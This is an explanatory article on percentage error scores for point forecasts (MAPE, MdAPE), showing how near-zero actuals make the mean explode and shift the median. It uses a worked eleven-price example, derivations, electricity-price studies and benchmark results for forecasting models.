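# Percentage error metrics for point forecasts and how near-zero actuals distort median absolute percentage error

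## Percentage errors and the scores built from them

A percentage error expresses how far a forecast missed as a share of the value that later occurred. A shop that expects to sell 120 coats and sells 100 has missed by 20 coats, or 20%. Analysts in business and economics average these percentages over many forecasts to compare forecasting methods or forecasters. Such an average was the main score in the M-competition, a contest between forecasting methods on 1,001 time series (sequences of values of one quantity over time) that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues reported in 1982. More than twenty years later, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) wrote in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* that most textbooks recommended the same score. They argued for a replacement, one of many that statisticians have proposed.

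### From one miss to a score

Percentage errors apply to point forecasts. A point forecast, written F, is a single number predicted for a quantity. The actual, or realised value, written A, is the number that then occurs. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) argues that forecasts should instead give a probability for every possible outcome, but he grants that decisions, market rules, reporting requirements and tradition often call for a single number.

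The absolute error, |F − A|, is the distance between the forecast and the actual. Forecasters disagree on whether an error should be the actual minus the forecast or the forecast minus the actual. Green and Tashman (2009), in *Percentage Error*, recall asking practitioners about this in an earlier survey and getting good arguments for both. The choice doesn't affect the absolute error, since 20 coats too many and 20 too few both count as 20.

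Dividing the absolute error by the size of the actual gives the absolute percentage error, or APE:

APE = |F − A| / |A|, expressed as a percentage.

For the coats this is 20 / 100, or 20%. One APE is too little to judge a forecaster by, so two common scores summarise many of them. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the sum of the APEs divided by their number. The median absolute percentage error (MdAPE, in some papers MedAPE) is the middle APE in order of size, or the midpoint of the two middle APEs if the number of forecasts is even.

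The MAPE and MdAPE can differ a good deal. Suppose three forecasts have APEs of 4%, 10% and 61%. Their MAPE is 25% and their MdAPE is 10%. If the largest error had been 610% instead, the MAPE would rise to 208% while the MdAPE stayed at 10%. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, compared six scores on 191 economic and demographic series and recommended the MdAPE for picking the most accurate method when many series are available. They liked it partly because it is a fixed rule. Analysts who discard extreme errors by hand have to choose how many to discard, and results are hard to compare when analysts choose differently.

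### Dividing by the forecast instead

A second version of the percentage error divides the same numerator by the forecast instead of the actual, |F − A| / |F|. For the coats it gives 20 / 120, or about 17%. Gneiting lists it among the commonly used scores as the "relative error". That name can be confusing because Armstrong and Collopy, among others, use it for the ratio of a forecaster's error to the error of a benchmark forecast.

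The choice of denominator matters most for large misses. When a positive quantity comes in below the forecast, the error is always smaller than the forecast, so dividing by the forecast can never give an error of 100%. *Some observations on the measurement of forecast error and accuracy*, an article from the Institute of Business Forecasting, objects that this dampens the error of forecasts that were too high. When the forecast is too low, dividing by it gives a larger percentage than dividing by the actual. A shop that expects to sell 100 coats and sells 400 has an error of 75% of the actual and 300% of the forecast.

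Most practitioners divide by the actual. Green and Tashman asked subscribers of *Foresight*, a practitioners' journal, and members of the International Institute of Forecasters' discussion list which denominator to use. According to SAS's *The Argument for Max(Forecast,Actual)* (2010), a blog post by the forecasting specialist Mike Gilliland, 56% chose the actual, 15% the forecast, and 29% something else, such as the average of the two. Gilliland calls the survey non-scientific, so these percentages are only a rough guide. In the forecasting library sktime, the function *mean_absolute_percentage_error* divides by the actual by default, but users can set it to divide by the forecast, and the result is still called MAPE. Anyone comparing MAPEs from different sources therefore needs to know which denominator each one uses. Below, APE, MAPE and MdAPE always mean division by the actual.

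### Why forecasters use percentages

The simplest reason to use percentage errors is that they have no units. Errors of 20 coats and 3 tonnes of wheat cannot be averaged together, but errors of 20% and 5% can. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2018), in *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of their forecasting textbook, give this as the reason percentage errors are so common in comparisons between data sets.

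Series measured in the same units can still differ greatly in size. If one item sells for 10 and another for 10,000, a small percentage error on the second can outweigh even large errors on the first. Armstrong and Collopy recount an example from the M-competition. In 1986 the economist Arnold Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate in the competition because it had the lowest root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error and is therefore in the units of the data. Two years later Chris Chatfield reexamined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series had largely determined the ranking. Percentage errors remove this effect of size, since a 10% miss counts the same on a cheap item as on an expensive one.

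Treating equal percentage errors as equally important is a choice that does not suit every purpose. A firm that holds too much stock loses money in proportion to the value of the stock. Armstrong and Collopy similarly object that losses in inventory control depend on the dollars tied up or the sales missed, and that a percentage has no obvious bearing on either. Someone comparing how much money forecasters' errors would have cost should be wary of giving a 10% miss on a box of matches the same weight as a 10% miss on a car.

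Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, trace percentage scores to inventory work, where a percentage loss is meaningful and easy to communicate. They add that those inventory series had very high volumes and no intermittency (periods of zero demand), so the actual values stayed well away from zero.

Managers seem to grasp percentages quickly, but their reactions depend on how the figure is framed. The SAS post reprints a letter from David Hawitt, a planning manager at a global technology company, who had noticed over many years that executives react very differently to "60% forecast accuracy" and "40% forecast error", although the two are the same result. The high error figure provoked knee-jerk reactions and unrealistic targets, while the accuracy figure led executives to ask how to improve it. He also found that management teams could not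 make sense of negative accuracy, such as the minus 156% that results from subtracting a 256% error from 100%. This is one manager's experience, but any error above 100% gives a negative accuracy, so a percentage error feels intuitive only while it stays below 100%.

Gneiting collects surveys of businesses and other organisations that show how widely the absolute percentage error was used. In a survey published in 1982, 9% of respondents used it. Three later surveys, from 1995, 2006 and 2007, put the share at 52%, 45% and 44%. The surveys reached different people, which may explain part of the jump after 1982. The later three roughly agree, though, and in each of them more respondents used the absolute percentage error than the plain absolute error or the squared error. Gneiting guesses that this is because businesses mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, none of which can be negative.

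### What the data must be like

One condition for using a percentage error is a meaningful zero, which means that a value of zero indicates there is none of the thing being measured. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos point out that temperature in everyday units fails this test because the zeros of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales are arbitrary. If the forecast is 12 °C and the actual is 10 °C, the APE is 20%. In Fahrenheit, the same forecast and actual are 53.6 °F and 50 °F, and the APE is 7.2%. Prices do not have this problem, because converting them from dollars to euros multiplies the forecast and the actual by the same number and leaves every APE unchanged.

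The other condition is that the values be positive. The APE is undefined when the actual is zero. It can be calculated for negative actuals because the denominator is an absolute value, but the result is hard to interpret. If an analyst forecasts a profit of 2 million and the company loses 2 million, the APE is 200%. It is also 200% if the forecast is a profit of 6 million and the company makes 2 million, although only the first forecast mistook a loss for a profit. Weisstein therefore defines the MAPE only for nonzero values in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia MathWorld, and calls it problematic where values can differ in sign. Gneiting restricts it further, to strictly positive quantities.

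Whether a quantity meets the conditions can depend on how the analyst expresses it. A share price is positive, but the share's monthly return, its rise or fall over the month, is often negative and sometimes zero. Hyndman and Koehler use the returns of the Walt Disney Corporation as one of their examples of data on which a MAPE breaks down. Researchers still overlook the conditions. Hewamalage and colleagues write that they regularly come across papers at leading machine-learning conferences in which researchers apply the MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1 because they believe it is a generic score for time series.

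Prices usually meet both conditions, and forecasters still use the MAPE for them. A recent example is *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from researchers at Google and the University of Virginia that tests how well large language models can forecast markets, weather, electricity demand and political events when given news reports. For market prices, each model received the previous fourteen days of prices and made forecasts over three and seven days for 10 commodities and the shares of 30 large companies. *LEAF* scored these forecasts by MAPE.

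No model beat the naive forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last observed one. For shares over three days, the naive forecast had a MAPE of 2.54% and the best language model had 2.61%. The gap was smallest for commodities over seven days, with 3.24% for the naive forecast and 3.29% for the best language model. Tan and colleagues conclude that forecasting exact market prices is infeasible because today's price already reflects all public information.

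The MAPE was a defensible choice for these prices. All of them were positive, and even the worst method in the comparison had a MAPE below 6%, so the typical miss was small relative to the price. Elsewhere in the benchmark, the researchers used differences in degrees rather than percentages to sort temperature changes into rises and falls, reasoning that percentage changes become "ill-defined" for winter temperatures near 0 °C.

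### Eleven prices and two forecasters

An APE grows without limit as the actual shrinks towards zero, so it can cause problems even for prices that are positive and have a meaningful zero. The invented prices below include three near zero. Two forecasters, P and Q, each gave one point forecast for each of eleven items. All figures are in the same currency. The last column shows the most recent price known when they made their forecasts, which is also the naive forecast.

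| Item | Actual | Forecaster P | Forecaster Q | Last observed price (naive forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 20 | 27 | 23 | 18 |
| 6 | 25 | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| 7 | 40 | 42 | 49 | 35 |
| 8 | 50 | 53 | 57 | 55 |
| 9 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 45 |
| 10 | 80 | 88 | 100 | 70 |
| 11 | 100 | 130 | 116 | 90 |

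Item 1 had an actual price of 0.02, and both forecasters predicted 0.50. The absolute error is 0.48, and 0.48 / 0.02 is 24, so the APE is 2,400%. For item 4, P predicted 14 and the actual price was 10, so the absolute error is 4 and the APE is 4 / 10, or 40%. P's absolute error on item 4 was more than eight times the one on item 1, but its APE was one-sixtieth as large.

P and Q gave identical forecasts for the three cheapest items. Of the other eight, P came closer on five and Q on three. P's worst miss was 30, on item 11, where Q missed by 16. On item 10, Q missed by 20 and P by 8. Both forecast too high on every item. Which is the better forecaster?

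## Why percentage errors explode near zero, and how to check for it

The two forecasters have nearly equal MAPEs, 348.9% for P and 349.3% for Q. Both are very high, even though neither forecaster missed by more than 40% on any item priced at 10 or more. The three cheapest items, which together cost 0.17, add 3,700 percentage points to each forecaster's total. The other eight, which together cost 375, add 138 points to P's total and 142.5 to Q's. The three cheapest items therefore account for about 96% of each MAPE, but only 2% of P's total absolute error.

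P's lead is also very fragile. It is 4.5 points in the totals, equivalent to an error of 0.0009 on item 1, whose price is 0.02. If Q had predicted one penny less for that item, 0.49 instead of 0.50, its APE there would have fallen from 2,400% to 2,350% and its MAPE to 344.8%. That would have outweighed all the differences between the two forecasters on the other ten items and put Q first.

### A fixed miss and a shrinking price

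For a fixed miss, the APE is proportional to 1/|A|, so halving the actual doubles the APE. A miss of 0.48, like the one on item 1, is 0.48% of a price of 100, 48% of a price of 1 and 48,000% of a price of 0.001.

A low price inflates the APE only when the forecast error is large relative to that price. A forecast of 0.022 for item 1, which cost 0.02, would have had an APE of 10%, the same as P's forecast for item 10, which cost 80. Here, a "near-zero actual" means one that is small compared with the usual size of the forecast error. A price of 0.02 is near zero if forecasts are typically off by 0.48, but not if they are typically off by 0.002. Even a price of 3 euros can be near zero in a market where forecasts are usually off by 4.

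### Why more data does not help

One might hope that a few enormous APEs would average out over a large sample. Often they don't, and a short derivation shows why.

Suppose a forecaster always predicts the same positive number m. Suppose also that the actuals are positive and have a positive density at zero, meaning that the share of actuals below a small value ε is roughly c × ε for some constant c above zero. Write the APE as a plain number, so that 1 stands for 100%. For any t above 1, the APE can exceed t only if the forecast was too high, because a positive forecast that is too low misses by less than the actual. The APE therefore exceeds t when m − A > tA, which is the same as A < m/(1 + t). For large t this gives

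P(APE > t) = P(A < m/(1 + t)) ≈ cm/(1 + t).

The probability of an APE above t thus falls only in proportion to 1/t. An APE above 2,000% is about half as likely as one above 1,000%, whereas it would be hundreds of times less likely if errors followed a bell curve.

Because APE is never negative, its expected value equals the area under P(APE > t) from t = 0 to infinity. Up to a large limit T, the tail contributes about cm × ln(1 + T) to that area. The logarithm grows slowly but without bound, so the expected APE is infinite.

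This also happens with forecasts that vary, if they stay some distance above zero as the actuals approach it. But if forecasts shrink in proportion to the actuals, so that every miss is at most, for example, 20% of the price, the average APE can't exceed 20% either.

For example, suppose prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and the forecast is always 50. Then c is 0.01, cm is 0.5, and the probability of an APE above t is exactly 0.5/(1 + t). One forecast in 20 has an APE above 900%, one in 200 above 9,900%, and one in 2,000 above 99,900%.

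A sample's MAPE is finite as long as it contains no zeros, but it does not converge as the sample grows. Suppose prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and every forecast is 50. Among n items, the cheapest typically costs about 100/n, so its APE is about n/2. Averaging divides this by n, so that single item adds about 50 percentage points to the MAPE whether the sample has a hundred items or a million. With ten times as much data, the lowest prices are typically about ten times closer to zero. This raises the typical MAPE by about 0.5 × ln 10, or 115 percentage points, although the forecaster is no worse than before.

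Real prices come in whole pennies, so they cannot get arbitrarily close to zero, and the expected APE is finite. If prices in the example start at 0.01 instead of 0, the expected APE is about 391%. But 229 of those 391 percentage points come from the 1% of items that cost less than 1. A sample of a few hundred items might contain two or seven of these, and its MAPE will depend heavily on how many it contains.

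### When the expected error is finite

How rare must near-zero actuals be for the expected APE to be finite? The exact answer comes from de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues (2016), in *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models*. They consider a random actual T and a fixed forecast m, and prove that the expected APE is finite for every m if and only if two conditions hold. The probability that T is exactly zero must be zero, and the sum

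Σ k × P(1/(k + 1) < T ≤ 1/k), taken over k = 1, 2, 3, …

must be finite, along with the matching sum for negative values. If either condition fails, the expected APE is infinite for every forecast except zero.

The sum estimates the average of 1/T for small T. It divides the range between 0 and 1 into bands, from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2, and so on. In band k, 1/T lies between k and k + 1, so the sum multiplies each band's probability by roughly the factor by which dividing by T inflates an error there. The condition holds if the probabilities of the bands fall fast enough near zero to offset the growing inflation.

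De Myttenaere and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, the probability of an actual between 0 and ε is ε, so the k-th term of the sum is 1/(k + 1), and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. In the second, the probability is ε², so the terms shrink about as fast as 2/k² and the sum is finite. Their example of the first case is a variable spread evenly between −1 and 1. Its expected APE is infinite for every forecast except zero. A forecast of zero misses by exactly the size of the actual, so its APE is always 100%, which is better than any other forecast's expected APE.

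The APE can have infinite variance even when its expectation is finite. In the ε² case, the probability of an APE above t falls in proportion to 1/t², which is just slow enough to make the variance infinite. The sample MAPE still converges, but more slowly than averages usually do, and the ordinary formula for its margin of error does not apply.

An earlier conference paper by the same team, de Myttenaere, Golden and colleagues' *Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015), relies on a stricter condition. It proves that choosing a model by its MAPE leads to the best possible MAPE as data accumulate, provided that every actual is at least some fixed distance λ from zero. If no forecast exceeds B, the APE then cannot exceed 1 + B/λ. The eleven prices formally meet this condition, with λ = 0.02 and a largest forecast of 130, but the resulting limit on the APE is 650,100%.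 The smaller λ is, the more data the guarantee requires. The researchers recommend the MAPE for positive quantities that stay well away from zero, such as the price of expensive goods.

### Dividing by the forecast moves the problem

Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual seems to fix the problem in this example. The APEs on the three cheapest items fall from 2,400%, 900% and 400% to 96%, 90% and 80%, and the averages over all eleven items fall to 34.0% for P and 35.1% for Q.

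This works only because neither forecaster predicted a price near zero. Suppose P had predicted 0.01 instead of 0.50 for item 3, which cost 0.10. The miss would have shrunk from 0.40 to 0.09, but 0.09 is 900% of the new forecast, so P's average error would have risen from 34.0% to 108.6%. The derivation of the 1/t tail also applies with the forecast and the actual exchanged, so the expected error is infinite if forecasts have a positive density at zero and the actuals do not shrink with them.

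All forecasters face the same actuals, so when the actual is the denominator, a zero affects everyone on the same item. When the forecast is the denominator, each forecaster has a different set of very large or undefined errors, and whoever predicts very low prices will have the most of them, even if those prices then occur.

### What happened in published comparisons

Exact zeros are common in ordinary data. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler applied four simple forecasting methods to three real series: the Disney returns, monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers, and a series from the later M3 forecasting competition. The methods were the historical average, the naive forecast and two kinds of exponential smoothing, which weights recent values more heavily than old ones.

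The Disney and lubricant series contain exact zeros, so their percentage errors were infinite, or undefined where the forecast was also zero. The M3 series contains consecutive equal values, which make the naive forecast's error zero and break scores that divide by that error. Of all the scores tried, only the MASE, which the paper proposed, could be computed for all three series. The paper stresses that such series are not unusual.

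A MAPE can also be finite but rank the methods wrongly, which is harder to notice than an infinite score. This can happen with electricity prices, which can fall to zero or below when supply exceeds demand. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, tested neural networks, linear regression models and ensembles (averages of several models' forecasts) on five power markets over two years. The results for Germany are below, in order of mean absolute error. The last column is the symmetric MAPE (sMAPE), which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the actual and so cannot exceed 200%.

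| Method (German market) | Mean absolute error (€/MWh) | MAPE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of the four networks | 3.413 | 94.4% | 14.1% |
| Network 4 | 3.592 | 90.6% | 14.7% |
| Network 3 | 3.706 | 100.2% | 15.5% |
| Network 1 | 3.716 | 77.1% | 15.0% |
| Network 2 | 3.850 | 137.4% | 15.4% |
| Ensemble of linear models | 3.955 | 122.4% | 15.7% |
| Best single linear model | 4.108 | 128.3% | 17.0% |

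The ensemble of networks had the lowest mean absolute error, 5% below that of the best single network. It also beat every other method in this market in a significance test on the absolute errors, so its lead was probably not luck. But it ranked third by MAPE, behind networks 1 and 4. Network 2 had a lower mean absolute error than every linear model, but the highest MAPE of any method.

Lago and colleagues attribute this to German prices that were negative or very close to zero, and conclude that researchers who forecast electricity prices should avoid the MAPE. Results from the other markets support this conclusion. Among the single models, the same model had the lowest MAPE and the lowest mean absolute error in only one of the five markets, the Nordic market, where every MAPE was below 7%.

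These results are old, but prices like those that caused them still occur. Wholesale prices in Germany were negative for 573 hours in 2025, or 6.5% of the year, up from 457 hours in 2024, according to the country's energy regulator (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Spain had 397 such hours in the first quarter of 2026, about 18% of the total, up from 48 in the first quarter of 2025, according to figures from the analytics firm Montel reported by Gilliver (2026). France had more than 200 hours of zero or negative prices by early May 2026, according to pv magazine's *Negative electricity prices in France hit a new record* (2026).

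The number of negative prices is only a proxy for the number near zero. It leaves out small positive prices and includes some far below zero, such as Germany's low of −€500 per megawatt hour in the second quarter of 2026. In the first quarter, however, every negative German price was fairly close to zero. The lowest was −€13.31, against an average of €102.17, according to SMARD's *Net export of electricity in the first quarter*, which uses the regulator's data.

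The share also changes a lot with the season. Germany had 172 negative quarter-hours in the first quarter of 2026, about 2% of the total. It had 1,006 in the second quarter, or 11.5%, according to SMARD's *Slight increase in generation and consumption* (2026). A forecaster whose skill did not change could easily have had very different MAPEs in the two quarters.

During the heatwave at the end of June, German prices ranged from −€0.92 to €747.10. A forecast of €3 for the lowest price would have missed by €3.92, an APE of 426%. A forecast of €400 for the highest would have missed by €347.10, an APE of 46%. The second error would matter far more to an electricity buyer, even though its APE is much lower.

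Evidence from outside electricity markets is thinner. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) scored a model of bicycle hire in Seoul and another of household power use, both of which have periods of very low demand. The bicycle model had a mean absolute error of 14.57 bicycles and a MAPE of 16.62%, which they write is dominated by low-demand periods. This is plausible, since a miss of 14.57 is about 1% when people hire 1,500 bicycles and 97% when they hire 15. However, the power model had a MAPE of only 3.49% despite its periods of very low demand. Liu and colleagues also do not show that using MAPE changes which model ranks first. Their results illustrate how low demand can inflate percentage errors, but the German results are much better evidence that this can mislead.

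### Checks to run before scoring

A few counts, none of which takes more than minutes, will show whether a data set has this problem.

The first check is the share of actuals that are smaller than the typical absolute error. The median absolute error of the naive forecast is a convenient measure of that error because it favours none of the competing forecasts. In the example it is 5, and three of the eleven prices, or 27%, fall below it. This share can be misleadingly high when a data set mixes cheap and expensive items, since forecasts of the cheap ones may be accurate to a fraction of a penny. The number of APEs above 100% is also useful, because each one is a miss larger than the actual. In the example these are the same three items. If the two counts disagree, the second is the better guide to whether the percentage errors explode.

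The next check is the share of the MAPE that comes from the largest 1% of APEs. If all APEs were equal, this share would be 1%. If they followed an exponential distribution, in which large values quickly become rare, it would be about 5.6%. In the example of evenly spread prices starting at 0.01, it was 59%. With only eleven forecasts, 1% is less than one item, so the natural substitute is the single largest APE, which accounts for about 62% of the MAPE for both P and Q. There is no standard cut-off, but when a handful of observations account for a large part of the MAPE, it mostly reflects the errors on those observations. Using the median instead prevents a few huge APEs from dominating the score, although near-zero actuals can still shift it.

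The analyst should also count exact zeros, negative actuals and cases where the forecast and the actual have opposite signs. Some zeros are not real. A database may store a missing price as 0, and rounding to the penny turns a price of 0.004 into 0.00. Other zeros are real, like the months when nobody bought the lubricant, and the analyst has to decide how to handle them and disclose that decision. A series that changes sign needs particular care because its values tend to pass close to zero.

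Scoring software may not give a warning when an actual is zero, so it is important to test how it handles one. The test needs only two forecasts, one of 11 against an actual of 10, which has an APE of 10%, and one of 1 against an actual of 0. The MAPE the software returns shows how it treated the second forecast.

| MAPE returned | Treatment of the zero actual |
|---|---|
| Infinity or an error message | Left as it is |
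| 10% | Dropped from the average |
| 5% | Counted as a perfect forecast |
| 55% | Counted as an error of 100% |
| An absurdly large number | Divided by a tiny positive number instead of zero |

The third row is the most dangerous, since it rewards a forecaster for every zero, however bad the forecast.

The analyst should then repeat the test with a forecast of 0 for the zero actual. This forecast is exactly right, but its percentage error is 0/0. Hyndman and Koehler leave this undefined, whereas de Myttenaere and colleagues set it to 1, which gives a perfect forecast an error of 100%. A program that drops undefined errors but keeps infinite ones can make a comparison unfair. If an item turns out to be free, a forecaster who predicted 0 has that item left out of the average, while a rival who predicted 0.01 gets an infinite MAPE.

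## How near-zero actuals shift the median

Taking the median instead of the mean lowers the two forecasters' scores from about 349% each to 30% for P and 20% for Q. It also makes the scores much steadier, because the largest of the eleven errors can grow without changing the median.

The number of extreme errors affects the median even though their size does not. Each near-zero item adds one error to the top of the sorted list, which moves the middle up by half a place. On the eight items priced at 10 or more, the MdAPE is 9% for P and 17% for Q, so P ranks first. Adding the three cheapest items puts Q first, even though the two sets of forecasts for those items are identical.

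### The size of the shift

Suppose that a share p of the actuals is near zero, with p below one-half, and that their APEs are all larger than the APEs of the other, ordinary items. Let H(x) be the share of ordinary APEs that are no larger than x. Over the range of the ordinary APEs, the share of all APEs that are no larger than x is then (1 − p) × H(x). The median is the point where this share reaches one-half:

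(1 − p) × H(x) = 0.5, so H(x) = 0.5/(1 − p).

The overall MdAPE is therefore the 0.5/(1 − p) quantile of the ordinary APEs, the value that this share of them does not exceed. *Robust statistics* (Loh, 2023) derives the same expression for the median of any data in which a fraction of the values is contaminated and lies entirely on one side.

The table shows the quantile for several values of p. The last column gives the resulting MdAPE for a forecaster whose MdAPE on ordinary items is 10%, if the percentage errors on those items follow a bell curve centred on zero.

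| Share of near-zero actuals | Quantile of the ordinary APEs | MdAPE in the bell-curve case |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 10.0% |
| 10% | 55.6% | 11.3% |
| 20% | 62.5% | 13.2% |
| 30% | 71.4% | 15.8% |
| 40% | 83.3% | 20.5% |
| 50% | 100% | No upper limit |

When near-zero items make up 50% of the data, the median lies between the largest ordinary APE and the smallest near-zero one. Above 50%, the median is the APE of a near-zero item. If the example had nine near-zero items like the first three instead of three, both forecasters would have an MdAPE of at least 400%. A summary's breakdown point is the share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and about one-half for the median, which Loh notes is the highest possible for any summary that moves with the data when every value shifts by the same amount.

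A small share of near-zero actuals raises the MdAPE only slightly. If near-zero prices had been as common in Germany as negative prices were in the first two quarters of 2026, their share would have risen from about 2% in the first quarter to 11.5% in the second. The median would then have moved from the 51st to the 56.5th percentile of the ordinary APEs. In the bell-curve case, that would raise the MdAPE from 10.2% to 11.6%, whereas the MAPE could have multiplied. The higher MdAPE would not mean that the forecaster had got worse.

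The formula also holds if the near-zero APEs merely exceed the quantile it gives. If some of them are smaller than that, the median shifts less, but this requires very good forecasts. If P had predicted zero for all three of the cheapest items, their APEs would have fallen from 2,400%, 900% and 400% to 100% each, but its MdAPE would still be 30%. To lower it, P would have had to come within 30% of at least one of the three prices, for instance by predicting between 0.014 and 0.026 for item 1.

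A result that the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964 suggests that replacing the median with another robust average is unlikely to avoid the shift. As Adrover and Ruiz (2025) recall in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, Huber showed that among summaries that move along with the data, the median has the smallest worst-case bias when an unknown fraction of the data is contaminated. His result concerns symmetric distributions, and APEs are usually skewed, so it does not carry over exactly. Unlike an analyst in Huber's setting, however, one scoring forecasts can use the actuals to identify which observations are near zero.

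### Why the ranking reverses

The reversal is easiest to see with the eight ordinary APEs of each forecaster in order of size.

| Place | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| Q | 12% | 14% | 15% | 16% | 18% | 20% | 22.5% | 25% |

When the errors on the eight ordinary items are sorted from smallest to largest, P has the smaller error at the first five ranks and the larger one at the last three. The median of these eight errors is halfway between the fourth and fifth, where P's errors are much smaller than Q's. Adding three near-zero items, whose errors rank above the other eight, makes the median the sixth of eleven errors, where Q's is smaller. This matches the formula, which moves the median to the 68.75% quantile of the ordinary errors when p is 3/11.

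| Near-zero items included | MdAPE of P | MdAPE of Q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 17% |
| One | 10% | 18% |
| Two | 20% | 19% |
| Three | 30% | 20% |

Including any two of the three cheapest items is enough to put Q first, since each has an APE far above 40%.

P is usually closer, but Q avoids large misses, so a buyer who can tolerate an occasional miss of 30% or 40% might prefer P, while other buyers might prefer Q. The number of near-zero items in the data doesn't affect that choice, and neither do forecasts that were the same for both.

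The MAPE avoids this problem because identical errors add the same amount to both forecasters' totals, so they cannot change who has the lower mean. P has the lower MAPE on the eight ordinary items (17.3% against 17.8%) and on all eleven (348.9% against 349.3%). However, a one-penny difference in a forecast for item 1 can outweigh everything else. Using the median removes that sensitivity but makes the ranking depend on the number of near-zero items.

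An analyst can check whether near-zero items could reverse two forecasters' MdAPE ranking by excluding those items and comparing the remaining APEs at each quantile from 50% to 0.5/(1 − p), where p is the share of near-zero items. If one forecaster has the smaller error throughout that range, including the near-zero items cannot reverse the ranking, provided both forecasters have large APEs on those items. If the lead changes within the range, the ranking depends on p.

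### More data makes the wrong answer look certain

A larger sample narrows the usual confidence interval for the median but does not reduce the shift, so the interval can close in on the shifted median and exclude the original one. *Robust nonparametric inference for the median* (Yohai and Zamar, 2004) calculates how often a standard nominal 95% interval, which runs between two values in the sorted data, would contain the median of the uncontaminated data if 10% of the observations were contaminated. The figure could be as low as 81.5% with 100 observations, 10.8% with 1,000 and 0.6% with 2,000.

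Near-zero actuals can easily produce these worst cases. Yohai and Zamar prove that the minimum occurs whenever all the contamination lies on the same side of the median, and the very large APEs caused by near-zero actuals all lie above it. They also offer a corrected interval that allows for a chosen share of contamination. In their simulations with 1,000 uncontaminated observations, allowing for 10% contamination made the interval about two and a half times as wide. The wider interval is more reliable but makes it much harder to distinguish two forecasters of similar skill.

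### The median says nothing about the worse half

Even when no actual is near zero, the MdAPE does not depend on how large the errors above the middle are. If P's three largest errors on the eight ordinary items had been 300%, 350% and 400% instead of 30%, 35% and 40%, its MdAPE on those items would still be 9%.

Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, considers estimates for many places at once, such as county populations. His main criticism of the MdAPE is that it keeps the disadvantages of the MAPE and adds insensitivity to large errors. A companion paper, *Total Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025), turns the second point into a formal requirement that the overall score get worse whenever any individual error does. The MdAPE fails this requirement because increasing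 the largest error does not change the median.

One of Coleman's examples illustrates both complaints, although he uses it to criticize the MAPE. Six areas have true values from 100 to 100,000. In the first set of estimates, every APE is 2%. In the second, the APE is 3% for the largest area, 1.7% for the next four and 2% for the smallest. The MdAPE falls from 2% to 1.7% and the MAPE from 2% to 1.97%, but the total absolute error rises from 3,322 to 4,124 because the estimate for the largest area is worse.

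Coleman's requirement is too strict for data with near-zero actuals. When a miss of 0.48 produces an APE of 2,400%, a score that is unaffected by it is useful. But the median treats a miss of 0.48 on a very cheap item the same as a ruinous miss on an expensive one if both APEs are above the median. An analyst who cares about ruinous misses needs a second score that reflects them.

### A forecast of zero always scores 100%

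A forecast of zero has an APE of 100% for every nonzero actual, so a forecaster who always predicts zero has an MdAPE of exactly 100%. A forecaster with an MdAPE above 100% has therefore done worse, by this metric, than one who always predicts zero.

Scores like this occur in *MacroLens* (Trirat, Kwak and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well various methods could value smaller US companies. One task was to estimate the market capitalisation (the total value of a company's shares) of 1,324 companies that were not in the trained models' training data. The methods included a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and several language models that newer ones have since overtaken. The last column below shows how well each method ordered the companies by value, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship.

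| Method | MdAPE | 95% interval | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 50.78% | 47.4% to 54.7% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.22% | 69.6% to 76.0% | 0.55 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 100.00% | 100.0% to 100.0% | 0.03 |
| EXAONE-4.5 | 428.20% | 354.0% to 531.3% | 0.07 |

A positive forecast that is too low cannot have an APE above 100%, so EXAONE-4.5's score means it valued about half the companies at more than five times their actual worth. Llama-4 Scout scored far better, but its rank correlation was no higher, and its valuations contained almost no information about which companies were worth more.

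The zero-width interval for Llama-4 Scout may reflect a large share of APEs at 100% rather than an unusually precise estimate. Trirat and colleagues computed their intervals by repeatedly resampling the same companies. If a large enough majority of the APEs are 100%, the median is 100% in practically every sample, and the interval has zero width.

Trirat and colleagues attribute the 100% to "degenerate near-zero" valuations. Llama-4 Scout's mean absolute error on the logarithms of the values was 15.08, which is a factor of about 3.5 million if these are natural logarithms. Elsewhere, however, they describe scores of exactly 100% as format failures. They report replacing unusable answers with zero in three other tasks but do not mention doing so in this one, so it is unclear whether the model gave tiny valuations or the scoring software turned unusable answers into them. Either way, an MdAPE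 of exactly 100% is a good reason to look at the individual forecasts.

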